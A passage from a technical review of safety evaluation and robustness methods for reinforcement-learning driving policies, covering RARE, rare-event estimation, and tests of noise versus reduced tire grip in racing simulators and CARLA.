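2. Pause the training and estimate the policy's goal probability E from every cell, with an error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence.
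3. Give each cell the weight 1 − E + 0.2.
4. Train for another 10,000 episodes using these weights, then go back to step 2.

There are ten such pauses, so training takes 110,000 episodes in total. A cell with a goal probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.25, and a cell with a goal probability of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.95, which is 3.8 times as much. The added 0.2 keeps the program from dropping easy cells entirely, since a network can forget how to handle a situation it is no longer trained on.

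Training can use the weights in two ways. In the first variant, they set the probability that an episode starts in a given cell. In the second, they affect how often the network learns from each step in its replay buffer, a store of past steps that training reuses. Each step gets the weight of the cell where its episode began, so the network learns more often from drives that started in high-weight cells.

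The tests used three maps, with 50% noise on Barto-big and River and 10% on Maze, whose long narrow passages are hard even with little noise. In experiments where the pauses measured expected reward instead of goal probability, the variance of the reward between cells mostly fell, by up to about 40%, and most clearly on Maze. When the pauses measured goal probability, the average probability rose on Maze and River, especially in dead ends, where the car must first move away from the goal. It did not rise on Barto-big, which has no such dead ends.

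*DSMC Evaluation Stages* gives the best result of several training runs for each method. This makes the size of the gains hard to judge, because the best run can improve while a typical run stays the same.

The pauses also require many simulated drives. By the worst-case formula, one pause on Barto-big could take up to 990 × 740, or roughly 730,000, compared with 10,000 training episodes between pauses. The compared methods had equal numbers of training episodes, and the evaluation drives were in addition to these. This hardly matters on a grid, where a drive takes almost no computation, but in a simulator that computes tire forces, the evaluation drives could easily take up most of the computing time. A developer using such a simulator would need regions much larger than single cells.

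Another weakness, which larger regions make worse, is that the method tests a single state from each region and assumes that it represents the rest. Even when each region is a single Racetrack cell, the method tests only a car at rest. A cell that is safe at speed 0 can make a crash unavoidable at speed 5, and a car that has just failed to brake will still be moving fast.

### RARE

Evaluation stages need a wide choice of starting positions to reweight, but many tasks have only one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a method called RARE. It saves states that the car passes through during training and starts later episodes from them. A saved state includes the velocity, so an episode can begin with the car already moving too fast toward a wall.

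The program can't keep every state, so it saves those from which the network can probably still learn. One sign is that the network's estimate of future reward jumps from one step to the next without a reward to explain it. The other is novelty, measured by a second network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network on that state. The error is larger when training has visited similar states less often. Before each pause, the program thins the collection to a fixed size (151 states for Maze) while keeping it as varied as possible.

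RARE also changes the criterion for extra training. Low goal probability alone is a poor guide on a slippery map, because some places are dangerous for any driver. RARE therefore uses regret, the gap between the best achievable goal probability and the policy's own:

R(s) = E*(s) − E_π(s)

Suppose the best possible value from one state is 0.30 and the current policy achieves 0.28, while from another state the best possible value is 0.90 and the policy achieves 0.50. Evaluation stages would give the first state more weight, although the policy can barely improve there. RARE concentrates on the second state because its regret is 0.40, compared with 0.02 for the first.

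The best possible value E* is normally unknown. RARE substitutes the highest value measured at a nearby state during any earlier pause, or 1 if there was none. This shortcut is sensible, but it can overlook states where the policy keeps failing. If the policy scores 0.1 at a state during the first pause and 0.1 again during the second, the estimated regret drops to zero, even if a good driver would succeed nine times out of ten. A minimum priority keeps such states in the training, but with less emphasis than they deserve.

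In the example that opens the article, the car starts in the lower right corner of a Racetrack map and has to drive up to the goal. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached a goal probability of 0.5, Go-Explore 0.65 and RARE 0.74. Go-Explore is an exploration method that, like RARE, restarts from saved states, but it prefers those it has visited least. Heat maps of the training explain the order fairly well. Deep Q-learning explored too little of the map, and Go-Explore returned to states less systematically than RARE, which trained most where its evaluations showed room for improvement.

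The full comparison covered three maps, with 50% noise on River and 25% on Maze and Hansen-bigger. On River, RARE did about as well as the alternatives. On Maze and Hansen-bigger, which are harder, RARE was tested in two variants, one that reweights the starts and one that reweights the replay buffer. Both beat deep Q-learning, deep Q-learning with prioritized replay, and Go-Explore. In MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent has to open a door and dodge moving obstacles, deep Q-learning never found the goal. Go-Explore found it, but RARE outperformed Go-Explore.

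Gros and colleagues also tested the regret criterion separately, on an extended Maze with a narrow alley at the bottom. Go-Explore never solved the alley. A version of RARE that used only low goal probability did solve it, but continued training there after the policy had little room to improve. Restoring the regret term shifted training elsewhere, and in the variant that reweights starting states it raised both the reward and the goal probability. Gros and colleagues designed this map to bring out the difference, so the size of the effect will not carry over to other maps.

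The averages in the main comparison include only the training runs in which the policy reached the goal at all. If three runs out of five ended at 0.8 and two never reached the goal, the reported figure would be 0.8, while a developer who trained once could expect 0.48. Excluding failed runs favors whichever method fails outright more often. It may well make RARE's advantage look smaller than it is, but the article doesn't give the number of runs excluded from each average.

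### Where the guarantee stops

The margin in "0.93 ± 0.01 at 95% confidence" covers only sampling error. It takes the simulator's hazard probabilities as given, and small errors in those can matter far more. Two simulated roads might differ only in that 10% of commands fail on one and 11% on the other. If both use the same random draws, each pair of runs stays identical until a command fails on only one road, which happens with probability 0.01 per step. Over 50 steps this happens at least once in about 40% of pairs, so the probabilities of reaching the goal can differ by up to about 0.4. The actual difference is usually much smaller, because most single failures do no harm. More runs at 10% noise won't reduce this difference, so estimates at several noise levels are more useful than one very precise estimate.

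Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that deep statistical model checking treats the network as a black box but also requires a formal, executable model of the driving problem. Such a model is easy to write for Racetrack, but few developers could write one for a city with traffic. The counting itself would work with any simulator that produces independent runs.

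RARE also has to put the car back into a saved state, including any hidden entries that affect the future. In PGTG, a program that restored the position and velocity but not a flat tire would train the policy on a different problem. If a simulator cannot restore saved states, Gros and colleagues suggest training another policy to drive to the saved state and handing over there, but on ice that policy may not reach it. RARE's published successes are also all on grids, and Scherer (2025), a bachelor's thesis on the method, notes that its effectiveness had been demonstrated only in discrete settings.

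### Counting failures that almost never happen

An error margin of 0.01 is too wide to be useful for a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, because an estimate of zero would be within that margin. The estimate needs a small relative error instead. Estimating a failure rate p to within 10% of its value at 95% confidence takes about 384/p runs, which is 3.8 million when p is 1 in 10,000. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples may grow sharply for rare events.

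Importance splitting is an established way around this, and Gros and colleagues describe RARE's restarts as related to it. The idea is to break a rare failure into a sequence of more common steps. Suppose a car hits a wall only if four braking commands in a row fail, each with probability 0.1, so that the crash probability is 0.0001. Instead of waiting for whole crashes, the program simulates until the first command fails and saves that state. It starts many new runs from there and counts how often the second command fails too, and so on. The product of the four fractions is the crash probability:

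P(crash) = P(1)·P(2 | 1)·P(3 | 2)·P(4 | 3)

Each fraction is near 0.1, so it is easy to measure. In this ideal case, about 14,000 short runs per stage, or 55,000 in total, give the same 10% precision as 3.8 million complete runs. The designer has to know in advance which states lie on the way to a failure, and the simulator again has to restore those states.

Splitting doesn't help if a single random event causes the crash, such as a slide into oncoming traffic. In that case the designer can use importance sampling, which makes the hazard more common in the simulation and corrects the estimate afterwards. Suppose a slide has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a crash in 40% of cases. The program instead simulates slides with probability 0.5 and counts each resulting crash as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. About 1,500 runs are then enough for a precision of 10%, compared with 960,000 without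 importance sampling.

The correction becomes unstable when the car can slide at many points in a drive. With 50 icy cells and a slide probability raised from 0.01 to 0.1 on each, a typical run has five slides and a weight of about 0.0007, while a run with only one slide has a weight of 10.7. A few unusual runs then determine the result. Raising the probability only on cells where a slide is dangerous avoids most of this instability. A rough heat map of the policy's crash probability is a reasonable way to find those cells.

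## Noise and changed tires in racing simulators

On Racetrack's grid, a command either works or fails. Racing simulators compute tire forces, so an experimenter can add an error of any size to a command or give the car worse tires for a whole race. Racing policies drive close to the friction limit, where even a small loss of grip matters. The scores from the 2020 to 2022 experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments already include the main contrast between brief random errors and lasting changes.

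### Noisy commands in MADRaS

*MADRaS* (Santara, Rudra and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator built on TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), an open-source racing program. TORCS updates its physics every 0.002 s and accepts a new command every 0.02 s. MADRaS can add noise to the observations. It can also add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a mean of zero to each command before TORCS receives it. Commands range from −1 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is severe, because about a third of the errors exceed a quarter of the full range.

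Santara and colleagues trained six policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All six drove the same car on the Corkscrew track, each under different noise. The researchers then tested all six on the same track, with observation noise and with action noise of standard deviation 0.5.

| Noise during training | Average fraction of lap covered | Average speed |
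|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 52.5 km/h |
| Observation noise | 0.19 | 30.8 km/h |
| Action noise, 0.1 | 0.12 | 30.0 km/h |
| Action noise, 0.5 | 0.64 | 48.7 km/h |
| Observation noise and action noise, 0.1 | 0.63 | 48.9 km/h |
| Observation noise and action noise, 0.5 | 0.68 | 46.9 km/h |

The policy trained under the test conditions drove about 80% farther than the one trained without noise, but 11% slower. Strong action noise alone produced most of the gain in distance.

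The second and third rows are hard to explain. Observation noise alone halved the distance and weak action noise alone cut it by two thirds, yet the two together raised it to 0.63. Chance differences between training runs seem more likely than a real effect, since Santara and colleagues averaged at least 100 test episodes per policy but report no results from different training seeds. They also don't give the size of the observation noise.

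Another of their experiments changed the car instead, on a track with a few slippery stretches. A policy trained on a 1,550 kg car covered 0.30 of a lap on average in five unfamiliar cars, and one trained on a 650 kg buggy covered 0.01. A third policy, which drove one of these two cars at random in each training episode, covered 0.48. Results also varied widely between cars. The first policy covered 0.77 of a lap in one new car but 0.001 in another that had the same mass and center of gravity as its training car.

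### One policy under several hazards

*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that lapped its track 0.15 s faster than the best of more than 50,000 human players. The policy observed the car's speed and acceleration, its angle to the track, the distance to the track edges and the curvature ahead, but nothing directly about the tires. The researchers then changed the conditions without retraining the policy.

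| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Observation noise up to 2% | Near-normal driving, still faster than the best human |
| Observation noise up to 9% | Slower, but no contact with the track edge |
| Delay up to 20 ms | Near-normal driving, sometimes slightly faster |
| Delay of 50 ms | 0.3 s slower |
| Delay of 100 ms | Late braking and wall contact in the sharpest curve, 1.4 s slower |
| Delay of 150 ms | Frequent collisions, more than 6 s slower |
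| More tire friction | Brief contact with the inner edge in two curves, 0.1 s slower |
| Less tire friction | Contact with the outer edge in the three sharpest curves |
| Another car, with less grip | Finishes, but sometimes overshoots sharp curves |
| Another track | Gets stuck in a hairpin and does not finish |

With less friction, the policy corrected its path well enough except in the sharpest curves. This fits the cornering formula, in which a 10% loss of grip widens the tightest possible arc by 11% at the same speed. In a curve with a 30 m radius that the policy previously took at the limit of grip, the car would drift more than 3 m outward. In a gentle curve, the tires don't need all their grip, so the same loss may change nothing. Fuchs and colleagues don't state how much they changed the friction, so the result can't be compared with snow or ice.

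Like lost grip, a delay always shifts the car in the same direction. At 50 m/s, a 100 ms delay makes the car brake 5 m late at every corner. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that training with the delay switched on might be enough to fix this.

### Why noise averages out and ice does not

Suppose a policy brakes from 16 m/s at a steady 5 m/s², with a new command every 0.05 s. On a dry road the car stops after 64 steps and 25.6 m. Now add an independent error to each step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s², half of the command. Like independent steering errors, these largely cancel, and over 64 steps the average deceleration is typically off by only

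2.5/√64 ≈ 0.3 m/s²

The stopping distance typically changes by about 2 m, in either direction.

If the car instead loses 2.5 m/s² of braking at every step, it needs 51.2 m to stop. The error at each step has the same typical size as before, but it changes the stopping distance more than ten times as much. A summer tire on snow would have about the same effect, since a friction coefficient of 0.26 limits braking to 2.6 m/s².

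The example leaves out the policy's own corrections, which widen the gap further. If a is the braking the policy commands and d the random error, the car's deceleration is

with noise: a + d
on a slippery road: min(a, μg)

When a noisy car slows too little, the policy can raise a from 5 to 8 m/s², which increases the deceleration by 3 m/s² on average. On the snowy road, the same correction has no effect. The policy would have had to brake earlier, which requires either advance information about the snow or driving more slowly throughout.

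Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) point out in *Race to Recovery* that steering harder can reduce cornering force, because a tire's sideways force, like its braking force, declines once the tire slips too far. They trained a racing policy that learned to drift, then trained it further to recover from loss of control, and the practice in sliding seems to have helped. Over 294 simulated starting states, the policy recovered nearly three times as often as a standard path-tracking controller and also beat a policy trained on recovery alone.

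Lasting disturbances are harmful even without a friction limit. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) compared four learned controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. All four coped well with independent noise on actions or observations. Even a small step disturbance, which begins at some moment and then stays, caused a large drop in performance. When noise acted directly on the cart and pole, performance fell steadily as the noise grew.

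Noise also stops averaging out when a control is at its limit. If the policy commands full throttle, noise can only reduce power. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a command of 1 averages about 0.8. The same happens to a car braking at its friction limit, so noise should hurt a racing policy more than one that stays below these limits.

The Gran Turismo Sport policy stayed off the track edge with 9% noise but hit it in three curves when the tires had less grip. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle ice.

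### New tires in every episode

*TC-Driver* (Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) made lasting changes part of training in the simulator of F1TENTH, a competition for one-tenth-scale race cars. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew a new friction coefficient from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1.0489 and a standard deviation of 0.0375.

The "TC" in TC-Driver stands for "trajectory-conditioned". A separate planner supplies a path, and the policy receives the next 30 points of it and learns to follow them. Ghignone and colleagues compared TC-Driver with an end-to-end policy, which has to find its own racing line, and with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly uses a model of the car to calculate the best commands for the next short stretch. The MPC model used the nominal tire parameters throughout.

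The test with changed tires lowered the mean friction by 0.2 (about five training standard deviations), and each controller drove 21 laps on the training track.

| Controller | Crashes in 21 laps | Average time of finished laps |
|---|---|---|
| TC-Driver | 3 | 53.5 s |
| MPC | 8 | 46.3 s |
| End-to-end policy | 20 | 59.0 s |

Both learned policies had trained with random tires, so the difference between them probably comes from the planned path rather than the randomization. Ghignone and colleagues give no crash rates for the training track with nominal tires, so it is unclear how many of the 20 crashes were due to the loss of grip.

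The advantage over MPC is less certain. If the two controllers were equally reliable, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five crashes about 16% of the time. TC-Driver was also much slower. Cornering force grows with the square of speed, so a car that follows the same line at 86% of the speed needs only 75% of the force, which would more than make up for a 19% loss of friction. TC-Driver may have avoided crashes largely because it drove slowly, and an MPC controller with a lower speed limit would have been a useful comparison. Ghignone and colleagues say that the result doesn't show superiority over MPC, since a version that learns its tire parameters could deal with the mismatch.

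The spread of the training values was set to half the deviation at which MPC no longer completed a lap, which puts that limit about 0.075 below the nominal friction. Nearly every test value should have been beyond that limit, so it is puzzling that MPC finished 13 of its 21 laps.

The tests on new tracks used nominal tires, so they measure how well the controllers handle unfamiliar tracks rather than changed tires. On three unfamiliar tracks, with 21 laps on each, MPC never crashed and had the fastest times. TC-Driver crashed in 8 of its 63 laps, all on the smallest track, and the end-to-end policy crashed in 24. MADRaS had reported a similar benefit from leaving steering and pedals to a simple controller. On 19 unfamiliar tracks, policies that chose only a target position and speed covered 0.71 of a lap, while policies that controlled steering and pedals directly covered 0.14.

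### Inferring the car from its recent motion

TC-Driver has no memory, so it must drive much the same way on good tires and bad ones. A policy that could work out what it is driving could brake late in one car and early in another. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained policies of this kind in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. SPARC trains two policies together:

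1. An expert policy receives the current observation and the car's true properties c, such as its mass and wheel radius. Part of its network, ψ, compresses these into a code z = ψ(c) of 64 numbers.
2. An adapter policy doesn't receive c. Its network φ takes the last 50 pairs of observation and action, h, and outputs an estimate ẑ = φ(h).
3. Training adjusts φ to reduce the squared error (z − ẑ)².
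4. The adapter copies the rest of its network from the expert and uses ẑ in place of z.

The history contains the necessary information because cars respond differently to the same command. A 6,000 N force from the engine accelerates a 1,000 kg car at 6 m/s² and a 1,500 kg car at 4 m/s². An older method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the expert first, freezes it and then trains φ. In SPARC, the adapter drives from the beginning of training, so φ learns from the situations its own errors cause.

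Grooten and colleagues ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were. They trained on the 400 or so most ordinary cars and tested on the rest, which included a racing kart and a pickup truck. The test cars were new to the policy, but their tires may not have been, because training used nine tire types at random. The first three columns of the table give the share of test cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training seeds.

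| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Rallycross | Grand Valley, before and after a game update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% | 93.2% → 74.8% |
| With history, but no code to match | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 94.2% → 72.8% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% | 95.2% → 81.6% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% | 98.1% → 97.1% |
| Given the true properties | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% | 93.2% → 91.3% |

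On Grand Valley, SPARC finished with only about three more cars in a hundred than a policy without memory. It was also slower on completed laps, although its reported average is better. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and count an unfinished lap as 2.0. SPARC averages 1.049 on this measure and the memoryless policy 1.064, but without the unfinished laps the averages would be about 1.030 and 1.016. SPARC may have been slower partly because it finished with difficult cars that the other policy crashed.

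A more controlled experiment varied a single car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% in training and between 50% and 150% in testing. SPARC finished in all but one of the settings outside the training range, and even the memoryless policy finished in 98.75% of them.

The last column is more relevant to hazards. In March 2025 the game's developers changed its physics, a lasting, unmodeled disturbance whose details Grooten and colleagues didn't know. They ran the old policies on the new version without retraining. The percentages are consistent with a set of 103 cars, of which SPARC lost one, the memoryless policy lost 19, and the policy that received a history but had no code to match lost 22. Memory alone therefore didn't help. But the figures appear to come from one training run per method, and nobody outside the developer can say whether the update changed grip.

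Giving a policy the car's true properties did not reliably work better than having it infer them. On the rallycross track, the policy that received the true properties failed with about 15% of the unfamiliar cars, while the policy that received nothing extra finished with all of them. Grooten and colleagues point out that the informed policy had no history to draw on. It may also have responded badly to values far outside its training range. Surface inputs could cause the same problem, with an unfamiliar friction value doing more harm than no value.

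SPARC's tests don't cover a sudden change. A car keeps its mass for the whole lap, so all 50 pairs describe the same car. When a car drives onto ice, the pairs still describe the dry road at first. At ten commands per second, replacing them all would take 5 s, and a car at 16 m/s covers 80 m in that time. The network might detect the change sooner, but these experiments don't show whether it does. The rallycross track alternates between dirt and tarmac, but the policies had trained on it, and the memoryless policy drove it equally well.

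### More training on the slippery track

A policy can also continue learning once the grip has changed. Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, tried this in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator. Their method, PIA, first trains a network on simulated laps to predict the car's motion and future reward. It then plans with these predictions and corrects them while driving on the new surface. These are the results at Silverstone for the best version, where a failure means leaving the track or stalling:

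| Grip | Best lap | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 112.2 s | 68.8 |
| Varying | 112.8 s | 46.6 |
| Low | 117.6 s | 25.6 |

Low grip raised the best lap time by only 5% but made failures 2.7 times as frequent, so lap times alone would miss most of the effect on performance. A policy trained from scratch on the low-grip track never completed a lap.

Some of PIA's initial data came from a simple vehicle model with fixed friction. Remonda and colleagues tested whether randomizing tire grip, mass, engine torque and rotational inertia in that model would help. The randomized data brought no improvement on its own, but combining it with laps from the detailed simulator raised the distance between failures from 11.3 to 13.3 miles. The best lap did not change.

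These results include practice on the new surface, so they don't show how a policy drives when it first encounters that surface. The same applies to *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026), which used small real cars. Policies trained on resin-coated floors and asphalt trained for another 15 minutes on polished concrete, where friction was 30% to 39% lower. The lower grip made adaptation considerably harder.

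## Loss of control and snow in CARLA

CARLA simulates ordinary streets, where a policy must handle lanes, intersections and traffic, often from camera images alone. A designer can make part of a street slippery with a friction trigger, or use the ready-made ControlLoss scenario, in which the car loses control on a bad road and must return to its lane.

### Friction triggers

A friction trigger is a box that changes the grip of any vehicle inside it. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* explains how to place one while the simulation is running, by setting its position, size and friction value. The tutorial's example has a friction of 0 and an extent of 700 cm in each direction. CARLA runs on the game engine Unreal Engine, which measures a box's extent from its center, so this box is 14 m long. A car at 16 m/s needs at least 0.9 s to cross it, during which braking and steering have no effect.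 If the car enters the box on a curve with a 50 m radius, it slides straight and leaves the box about 2 m off its line, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

The box doesn't change how the road looks, so a policy that drives from images gets no warning. This lets experimenters vary grip and appearance separately, for example with ice that looks like dry asphalt in one run and a white road with full grip in another.

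According to CARLA's *FrictionTrigger.h*, the trigger stores each vehicle's friction values on entry and restores them on exit. It holds a single friction value, so it isn't suited to a road with ice under the left wheels and asphalt under the right. For such a road, the designer can set each wheel's friction directly, using the method in CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics*.

CARLA's current code multiplies the friction force by the friction value, so this value is not simply the friction coefficient μ. The older code gives a normal tire a value of 3.5, far above the coefficient of any measured road. If 3.5 corresponds to a real coefficient of about 1, a value of 0.5 would correspond to about 0.14, as slippery as ice. If 0.5 is the actual coefficient, the road is no more slippery than some wet asphalt. A braking test would settle the question, because the stopping formula gives μ from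 a measured stopping distance.

### What ControlLoss does to the car

ControlLoss belongs to ScenarioRunner, the program that stages traffic situations in CARLA. CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios* describes it as a loss of control due to bad road conditions, after which the car has to regain control and correct its course. This leaves open what actually disturbs the car. The release notes of CARLA's ScenarioRunner give a better idea, and the answer depends on the version:

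| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.9.2 | First release of ControlLoss, along with a behavior that adds noise to a vehicle's steering and throttle |
| 0.9.7 | Fix for the placement of debris on the road |
| 0.9.10 | Removal of the scenario's default randomness |
| 0.9.15 | "Actual noise" on the controls of the tested car, but only during routes; fix for debris that floated above the ground |

The hazard therefore consists of disturbed commands and some debris. The entries for ControlLoss contain no mention of a change in grip. Version 0.9.10 added a behavior named UpdateRoadFriction, which changes road friction during a run, but it appears in the notes as a separate building block.

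The words "actual noise" suggest that before version 0.9.15 the noise didn't properly reach the tested car during routes. The policy's new command at each step may have overwritten the command that the scenario had altered. A good result on ControlLoss from an earlier version is weak evidence that a policy can recover, because the car may have driven past some debris with its controls intact.

Even when the noise works, the scenario is a poor substitute for ice, because the tires keep their full grip and the policy can steer against the errors. A camera-based policy could also learn to slow down when it sees the debris and still have no response to black ice.

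### Grip in CARLA's benchmarks

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public ranking of driving systems. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* takes its scenarios from a classification of pre-crash situations by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The first is ControlLoss, listed as "Control loss without previous action". The other 23, counting variants, involve traffic, obstacles, pedestrians or parking. A system could therefore recover badly from a loss of control and still rank well if it handles the other scenarios.

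Newer collections of difficult cases haven't filled this gap. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) presents 32 corner cases for CARLA, including a billboard that resembles a stop sign, a runaway shopping cart and luggage that falls off a roof. It offers nine weather settings, but the cases it describes concern appearance, behavior and obstacles. Showing snow or rain tests how a policy handles low grip only if the designer also lowers the friction.

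*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic conditions and goal, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it. The success rate of seven learned driving models was on average 22.8% lower on the routes with unfamiliar situations than on the standard ones. In one test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models scored zero on this test, despite almost perfect scores on the standard routes.

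The 17 new scenario classes fall into four categories. The first adds objects that the car should ignore, the next two change the appearance or layout of things it should avoid, and the last requires unusual behavior. *BLUE* (2026) gives crossing animals and a fully blocked road as examples. None of the categories involves a change in grip, so the car should respond to commands as usual.

The paired design would suit a grip test well, because an experimenter could copy a route, add a friction trigger and change nothing else. The one difficulty is that some icy routes are impossible for any driver. Gerstenecker and colleagues check whether their own routes can be completed by using a rule-based expert that receives the exact state of the simulation. Its success rate was 97.0% on the standard routes and 95.3% on the altered ones, so nearly all the altered routes were solvable. An icy version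 would need an expert that also receives the friction.

### Lane keeping on a snowy road

In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025) trained policies in CARLA to keep a car in its lane in snow, with the friction coefficient lowered to 0.6. They also drew artificial snowflakes into the camera images and randomly removed lane markings, as if snow had covered them.

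The first of the two proposed policies, AR-RDPG, works in stages. One network removes the snowflakes from the image, and another estimates the center of the lane as a curve with four coefficients. The driving network receives this estimate along with the car's speed, heading and distance from the lane center. It is recurrent, so it carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step.

The second policy, AR-CADPG, has no recurrent memory and learns directly from the image and the same three measurements. An attention layer gives each region of the image a weight between 0 and 1, so the network can ignore irrelevant parts.

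Both build on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands such as steering angles. DDPG trains two networks. The critic Q(s, a) estimates future reward, as the network in deep Q-learning does, and the policy π(s) learns to choose actions for which this estimate is high.

### Training against an adversary

The "AR" in both names stands for "action-robust". During training, a second policy π̄, the adversary, interferes with the commands, and the car receives a blend:

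ã = (1 − α)π(s) + απ̄(s)

Aghdasian and colleagues set α to 0.1. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1, the policy steers 0.2 to the right and the adversary steers fully left. The car then steers 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. The stated objective is to find the policy that does best against the most harmful adversary:

max over π, min over π̄:  E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, ãₜ)]

Here r is the reward, E the average over runs, and γ = 0.95 the discount factor.

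The idea comes from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), which defines two kinds of interference. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over completely with probability α and otherwise does nothing. In the noisy version, it shifts every command a little. In the steering example, the probabilistic adversary would leave the command at 0.2 in nine steps out of ten and change it to −1 in the tenth. The average is again 0.08, but a car at speed reacts very differently to an occasional full turn than to a steady pull. Aghdasian and colleagues' blend is the noisy version, although their list of settings describes α as a probability.

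The match with the objective is less clear in the training rules. The critic learns from this target:

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The action in the next state s′ is the policy's own, without the adversary's share. The policy update also improves the critic's rating of the undisturbed action. Under the rules as printed, the critic learns what an action is worth if nobody interferes afterwards, and the policy optimizes for that case. The adversary still affects which situations come up in training, but so would ordinary random exploration. Both rules would have to use the blend ã to pursue the stated objective. The code used in the experiments may do this correctly. If it follows the printed rules, the adversary contributes less to the two new policies than their names imply, and DDPG with random command errors of the same size would be an important control.

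A correctly trained action-robust policy would also be only partly protected on snow. With α = 0.1, the adversary can change a command by at most 0.2. It can push the same way at every step, which makes it a better model of a lasting hazard than independent noise. But the policy can cancel that push with a larger command. In the steering example, a command of 0.33 would produce the intended 0.2. On a slippery road, this correction fails once the front tires have reached the limit of their grip.

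With Tessler and colleagues' method, a designer only has to choose α instead of specifying a range of physical conditions, but they acknowledge that this means the method can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance. They found that their training improved performance even without disturbances, so a better score for an action-robust policy doesn't by itself show that it copes better with low grip.

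### The results at a friction coefficient of 0.5

For the test, Aghdasian and colleagues lowered the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5 and had each policy drive 50 random routes. Training and testing used the same four CARLA maps. The baselines were DDPG and AR-DDPG, which adds an adversary but no memory. The errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE) in the car's sideways position, which weight large deviations more heavily.

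| Policy | Lane information | Adversary | Memory | RMSE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Estimated centerline | No | No | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| AR-DDPG | Estimated centerline | Yes | No | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| AR-RDPG | Estimated centerline | Yes | Yes | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| AR-CADPG | Camera image | Yes | No | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

AR-CADPG had 45% less error than DDPG. Adding the adversary to DDPG reduced the error by 19%, and the rest of the reduction came with the other changes to the networks. The study reports no results from different training seeds, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the error varied along a route, not between training runs.

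Aghdasian and colleagues describe a friction coefficient of 0.5 as typical of icy roads or compacted snow. This is high for ice, since no tire in Svendenius's measurements exceeded 0.16 on it. The drop from 0.6 in training to 0.5 in testing is also small. By the stopping formula, a car at 16 m/s needs 22 m to stop at 0.6 and 26 m at 0.5. The highest speed at which it can take a curve falls by only 9%.

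The change may not have affected the driving. A car taking a curve of 25 m radius at 8 m/s needs a friction coefficient of 0.26, so it would stay well within its grip at either value. The reward favored slow driving by penalizing heavy throttle use, but the study doesn't give the speeds or explain how the coefficient was set in CARLA. If 0.5 was CARLA's own tire friction setting, which defaults to 3.5, the road could have been far more slippery than a coefficient of 0.5 would normally mean.

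The effects of grip and visibility on the error also cannot be separated, because snowflakes, missing markings and low friction were all part of the same conditions, and there is no result for a clear, dry road. For example, memory may have helped AR-RDPG beat AR-DDPG by letting it detect how the car was sliding or retain the lane's position across gaps in the markings. The second explanation seems more likely, since friction was constant throughout training and learning to infer it would have had no benefit. Testing clear and snowy views, each with high and low friction, would separate the two effects. With 50 matched routes in each of the four conditions, this would take 200 runs per policy.

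The errors in the table may come from a perception problem. For a single route, the squared RMSE equals the squared mean error plus the squared standard deviation of the error. Applying this formula to the table's averages gives a constant offset of about 0.36 m for DDPG and 0.20 m for AR-CADPG, which would account for about three quarters of the squared error. A misjudged lane center would produce such an offset more readily than a car sliding left and right through a series of curves.

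The definition of the error adds to this doubt. Aghdasian and colleagues define it as the predicted sideways position minus the true one. If "predicted" refers to the perception system's estimate, the table measures how accurately the car estimated its position, and a car could slide out of its lane with an error of zero. They interpret the figures as the distance from the lane center, which would make more sense for comparing controllers, but the formula doesn't establish that.

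Even under that interpretation, the error is a poor measure of safety. An episode ended when the car crashed or left its lane, and the simulator then reset the car. The study doesn't report how often episodes ended this way. Suppose one policy drives 1,000 steps with an error of 0.3 m, and another drives 100 steps with an error of 0.2 m and then slides off the road. The second could have the better score, because the error stops accumulating when the episode ends. A goal probability for each policy, or a count of lane departures, would show the difference.

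### Oil on a model track

Aghdasian and colleagues also tested the two new policies on a JetRacer, a small robot car with a camera and an onboard computer. They built a track from tatami mats, left out some of the lane markings, scattered artificial snow and added patches of oil to reduce grip. Before the test, they trained the policies further on a limited set of real drives.

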